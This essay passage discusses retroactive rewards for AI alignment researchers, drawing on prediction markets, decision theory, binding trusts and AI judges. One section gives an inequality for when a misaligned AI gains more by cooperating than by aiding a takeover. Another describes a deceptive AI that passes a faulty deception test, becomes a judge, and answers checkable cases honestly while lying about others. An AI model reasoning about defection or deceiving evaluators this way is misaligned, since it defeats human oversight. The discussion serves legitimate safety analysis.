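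In the discussion of *Manifold If okay AGI why*, Yudkowsky's post announcing the market, a reader questioned the definition of "okay", saying that a future in which humanity received 0.00002 per cent of the possible value would still feel great. Yudkowsky replied that his threshold of 20 per cent was arbitrary and personal, and roughly the level below which he would keep looking for something better. A contract to reward alignment research would need a more practical definition, because people could be alive, comfortable and able to judge old research in a future far below that threshold. The contract could require that a named panel can still meet and a named trust can still pay.

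### Rewarding the people who helped

Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher, has considered a much larger reward than any fund could offer. If AI turns out well, humanity may have vast resources to divide, possibly including other galaxies. He discusses four ways of dividing them:

- in proportion to what people already control, including AI systems
- equally among everyone now alive
- wherever they would do the most good, without favouring existing people
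- in proportion to the social value that people created in the past, as later judges assess it

The last is retroactive funding on the largest possible scale. Hubinger thinks it gives people today the best incentives, whereas the first encourages them to seize control of AI systems instead of making them safe. The incentive works only if people already expect the reward, which is one reason he wrote about it.

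He doesn't endorse the past-merit rule, though, and counts a future that simply followed it as a failure. Those who did the most good before advanced AI might use their share badly afterwards, which he thinks could be a moral catastrophe. Of the options he lists, he prefers some combination of the last two, but he would rather ask an aligned superintelligence what to do.

A critic replied that the incentives are bad too. Suppose a researcher can choose between two plans. Plan A has a 90 per cent chance that everyone dies and a 10 per cent chance that she saves the world. Plan B has an 85 per cent chance that everyone dies and a 15 per cent chance that someone else saves it. Everyone else should want plan B. With 8 billion people alive, plan A's extra five percentage points of risk amount to 400 million expected deaths.

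But the researcher gets the great reward only under plan A. If her own survival is worth 1 to her and the reward is worth x, plan A is worth 0.10 × (1 + x) to her and plan B is worth 0.15. She therefore prefers plan A if the reward is worth more than half as much to her as survival (x > 0.5). A deposit or insurance policy could discourage some of the similar harmful gambles discussed earlier, but neither would do much here, because if she loses this gamble, she and everyone she owes will be dead.

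The critic suggests capping each person's reward, so that someone among the most helpful 1 per cent receives about as much as the person who saved the world. If the researcher would earn the same x for helping under plan B, B is better for her whatever x is. The cap would also remove most of the extra reward for a large personal sacrifice. It might still not deter someone who was especially selfish, or whose help under plan B would not earn the full amount.

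### Can a judge reward the right risk?

The critic's main proposed fix is to base the reward on expected value. Judges would ask how much good people could reasonably have expected from the researcher's choice, given what she knew. Plan A made survival less likely than plan B did, so it would earn nothing even if it succeeded. This resembles the proposal to judge an impact certificate partly by its expected value, but the judges would all live in a world where the gamble had succeeded.

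That makes the calculation hard. Suppose the evidence in 2026 made it equally likely that plan A had a 10 or a 20 per cent chance of success. The average is 15 per cent, so the plan was no better than B. After it succeeds, a careful judge should think the higher figure twice as likely as the lower one, which raises her estimate to 16.7 per cent. This update is correct, but if she pays according to it, she will reward an improvement that nobody had reason to expect in 2026. Outcome bias would raise her estimate further.

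Another participant proposed giving everyone an equal claim on the future and reducing it for those who had endangered the world. Someone whose actions killed everyone in two-thirds of possible histories would keep a third of her claim. Nobody would be punished with a life worse than nothing. The critic objected that uncertainty about an alignment method is more like not knowing the thousandth digit of pi, which is the same in every possible history, than like not knowing how a coin will land. A plan might look 80 per cent likely to kill everyone because nobody understands the method. If the method turns out to be sound, judges will find that it would have worked in nearly every history, and the researcher will keep almost her whole claim.

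Judges would therefore have to reconstruct what a careful person would have believed in 2026. If they used the researcher's own estimate, they would pay overconfident people more. For example, Isaac King, who created Manifold's *If humanity survives to 2100*, plans to ask philosophers, forecasters, AI professionals and superintelligences in 2100 what probability people should have given in 2023 to an AI catastrophe before 2075. One trader expects enormous hindsight bias. Another replies that people have managed to estimate the danger of the Cuban Missile Crisis without it. Forecasts that researchers and their critics recorded before the event would help, but judges would still have to decide whose forecasts had been reasonable.

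### Would anyone pay without a contract?

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, sold some of the credit for his parties to the Impact Purchase in 2015. He expects that if humanity gets through the arrival of advanced AI well, many people will want to reward those who helped, and he plans to spend some of his own resources that way. He thinks there is about a 70 per cent chance that later civilisations will, in that case, devote a decent amount to such rewards. If the chance of getting through well is 50 per cent, the overall chance of such rewards is about 35 per cent. This estimate doesn't cover how much a particular researcher would receive.

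Thomas Kwa, an AI safety researcher, is much more doubtful. He posted a summary of historical cases, written by Anthropic's model Claude, which concludes that later societies often honour people but rarely pay them. Darwin and Marie Curie are honoured with statues and prizes, but their descendants receive no continuing payments. Thomas Jefferson died in debt. Governments have paid some survivors of the Holocaust and of the internment of Japanese Americans, but as compensation for injustice. Veterans' benefits are closer to a retroactive reward, although governments usually promise them in advance. According to the summary, a civilisation with almost unlimited resources might behave differently.

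Another participant pointed out that states have long given wealth and titles to victorious generals. These rewards can be unreliable too. After the Duke of Marlborough won the battle of Blenheim in 1704, the British state began funding a palace for him. It stopped paying in 1712, after he fell from favour, and he later resumed construction at his own expense.

Kwa would be more confident if an AI company, a government or anyone else with substantial control over the future had mentioned paying at a meaningful rate, but as far as he knew, none had. His example of such a rate is one hundred-millionth of humanity's future resources for each one-in-a-million reduction in the chance of catastrophe. At that rate, even preventing a catastrophe that would otherwise certainly kill everyone would cost only 1 per cent of those resources.

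The two also disagree about whether later people would have a reason to pay. According to causal decision theory, a person should choose the action with the best consequences. By the time a later civilisation pays, the research is already finished, so the payment cannot cause it. Someone who cares only about getting the research done should therefore keep the money.

Functional decision theory and updateless decision theory can give a different answer, because they take into account how other people predict a choice. The philosopher Derek Parfit's example is a traveller stranded in the desert. A driver offers to take him to town for money, but the traveller can't pay until they arrive, and the driver is good at spotting people who won't. A traveller who follows causal decision theory wouldn't pay once in town, because he would gain nothing by it. The driver foresees this and leaves him in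 the desert. A traveller who follows functional decision theory would pay, because the driver's decision depends on whether he expects to be paid, so the driver takes him to town. The same reasoning would support rewarding past alignment work if researchers today can predict which future people would pay.

Habryka compares rejecting the basic idea to disbelieving evolution, and expects smarter people to accept it. He also argues that workplaces and prize committees already reward good work after the fact. But an employer who refuses to pay a bonus may lose staff and reputation, so the reward is partly an investment in future work. Another commenter knew of no workplace that retroactively rewarded people after they had left.

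Wei Dai, who first proposed updateless decision theory, thinks Habryka is far too confident. He argues that the newer theories may be wrong, and that nobody has made them precise enough to calculate what they imply about a bargain between people today and a superintelligence. Intelligence doesn't guarantee philosophical skill, so smarter people might not agree. Even if causal decision theory is wrong, the correct theory might still imply that paying past humans provides almost no incentive.

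The desert example shows why that last doubt matters. If the driver can't read faces and thinks every traveller is equally likely to pay, a traveller gains nothing from being honest. Researchers in 2026 know very little about how people or AI systems will make decisions after advanced AI. If they would put the chance of a reward at 35 per cent whether or not it was coming, the later decision to pay would not affect their work. Dai's argument seems stronger for payments that depend only on such reasoning. A public promise gives researchers something to base a prediction on, and it gives later people an ordinary reason to pay, which is that they or their predecessors said they would.

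Informal gratitude also leaves it unclear who should receive the money. Habryka wants to reward people who helped, but that could mean the researcher or an investor who bought the researcher's certificate. Investors need to know which before they pay for the work.

### What would make a promise binding?

A written contract can settle who receives the money, and an independent trust can keep the donor from spending it on something else. Suppose there is a 60 per cent chance that humanity survives the next ten years, and a 70 per cent chance that courts and property rights survive if it does. At the 10 per cent yearly risk assumed earlier, a donor's promise has about a 35 per cent chance of lasting ten years, so the overall chance of payment is about 15 per cent. Replacing the donor with a trust that is 95 per cent likely to survive and keep its terms raises the overall chance to about 40 per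 cent. Most of the remaining risk is that humanity, or its courts and property rights, will not survive, and a trustee can do little about that.

The trust would also need assets that keep their value. *By default capital will matter more than ever after AGI* argues that money will most likely still matter after AGI, because wealth, factories and data centres will become more important relative to people's work as AI replaces human labour. That would favour a trust that owned a broad range of productive assets over one that promised a fixed sum in dollars. But the essay also predicts that existing powers will become more entrenched and have less reason to care about people, so a small trust's legal rights might offer little protection if a powerful government or company wanted its assets.

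Even a reward that is eventually paid can fail to motivate anyone. If advanced AI makes most people rich, an extra $1 million may mean little to them. If well-being rises with the logarithm of wealth, as economists often assume, an extra $1 million is worth about 25 times as much to someone with $100,000 as to someone with $10 million. A researcher who expects to be rich in every future where she gets paid has little financial reason to work harder now. Public recognition might hold its value better, since not everyone can be famous for the same discovery.

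The problem of making a believable promise also arises in proposals to pay AI systems. *Let's compensate misaligned AIs that help us prevent AI takeover*, which deliberately argues its case strongly to provoke disagreement, proposes rewarding AIs that cooperated with people when they could have helped other AIs take over. People would pay once they had solved alignment and had better tools for checking what each AI had done. An AI should cooperate if

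U(pay) × p > [U(takeover) − U(pay)] × d

Here U is how much the AI values each outcome, p is the chance that humans stay in control even if it defects, and d is how much its defection lowers that chance. Suppose an AI values takeover at 100 and the promised payment at 60, and p is 70 per cent. If its defection would lower humans' chance of staying in control from 71 to 70 per cent, it should cooperate if it thinks people are at least 2.4 per cent likely to keep their promise. If its defection would lower humans' chance from 90 to 70 per cent, it should cooperate only if it thinks people are at least 37 per cent likely to keep the promise. An unreliable promise might therefore influence a weak AI but not a powerful one.

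The proposal concedes that people who have won may not want to spend resources on whatever a misaligned AI values. It suggests that companies put their promises in writing, publish them where AIs will see them and set money aside. When an AI admits that it is misaligned, companies would also reward it immediately in a safe form, such as time on a secure computer. Keeping these small promises would make the promise of a larger reward later easier to believe.

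Human researchers could use the same evidence. A fund that promised rewards in 2036 could pay for some older work in 2027, under the rules it planned to use later. The start-up Impact Markets considered a variation in which funders would pay after each year that humanity survived, and again after humanity had survived a year with AGI. The company spent about two years trying to start something of this kind, but could find no retroactive funders after FTX collapsed.

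### Could an AI be the judge?

Habryka advises researchers not to worry much about making their contributions easy to see, because he expects a superintelligent civilisation to be very good at finding out who did what. An AI judge could read every paper, message and experiment log that survived. It could also rerun old experiments on archived models, look for rival teams that were close to the same result, and compare thousands of projects with little effort. This evidence might show how much a method sped up progress, which a human panel would struggle to establish.

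Habryka also expects to use simulations of the past, though another participant worried that detailed simulations might contain people who really suffer. Habryka thinks some suffering could be justified but isn't sure, and would put off the decision until he was wiser. A judge who didn't run such simulations would have to accept that some evidence is gone. If an idea came from an important conversation between two researchers that neither recorded, even a more intelligent judge might still be unable to tell whose idea it was.

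Forecasters have already considered using AIs as judges for nearer-term questions. *Request for comments on AI related prediction market ideas* proposes a market on whether AGI will lead experts to agree on a safe way to increase AI capabilities, to be settled mainly by asking three leading AIs whether at least 90 per cent of leading developers have agreed on a clear plan. If each AI were right 90 per cent of the time and their mistakes were independent, the majority would be right about 97 per cent of the time. Asking three would be no better than asking one if all three had learned the same mistake from similar training data.

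People can check the answer to that question themselves, because it is about what developers have agreed. Asking an AI which alignment methods worked is riskier, because its answer may depend on whether those methods succeeded in aligning it. Suppose a deceptive AI passes a faulty test for deception, and developers later make that AI the judge. It has reason to rate the test highly and reward its inventors, since that would keep the test in use. It might also give a low rating to a method that could have exposed it. Researchers who expected such a judge would earn more by making AIs look safe than by finding out whether they were.

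A related option in Yudkowsky's market is that having AI do humanity's alignment research "just works as a plan". It was priced at 9 per cent, with 593 traders. The option's wording suggests that this could happen if the proposals that most impress human judges are also honest and successful. An AI judge's verdicts would have to meet the same condition. Funders could rely less on this condition if they paid only when there was evidence people could check, such as a repeatable attack that defeats a method. They could also test the AI judge by mixing in work whose value people already know, though an AI that recognised those cases could judge them honestly and lie about the rest.

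Chen guesses in *What happened to impact markets?* that the last retro buyer may be an aligned superintelligence. Such a buyer would exist only if alignment had succeeded, which avoids the problem of a dishonest judge. It would also probably know more about the research than any human panel. But an aligned AI does what people intend, so it would pay past researchers only if the people directing it wanted it to, or if they chose to respect instructions that someone had left with money for this purpose.
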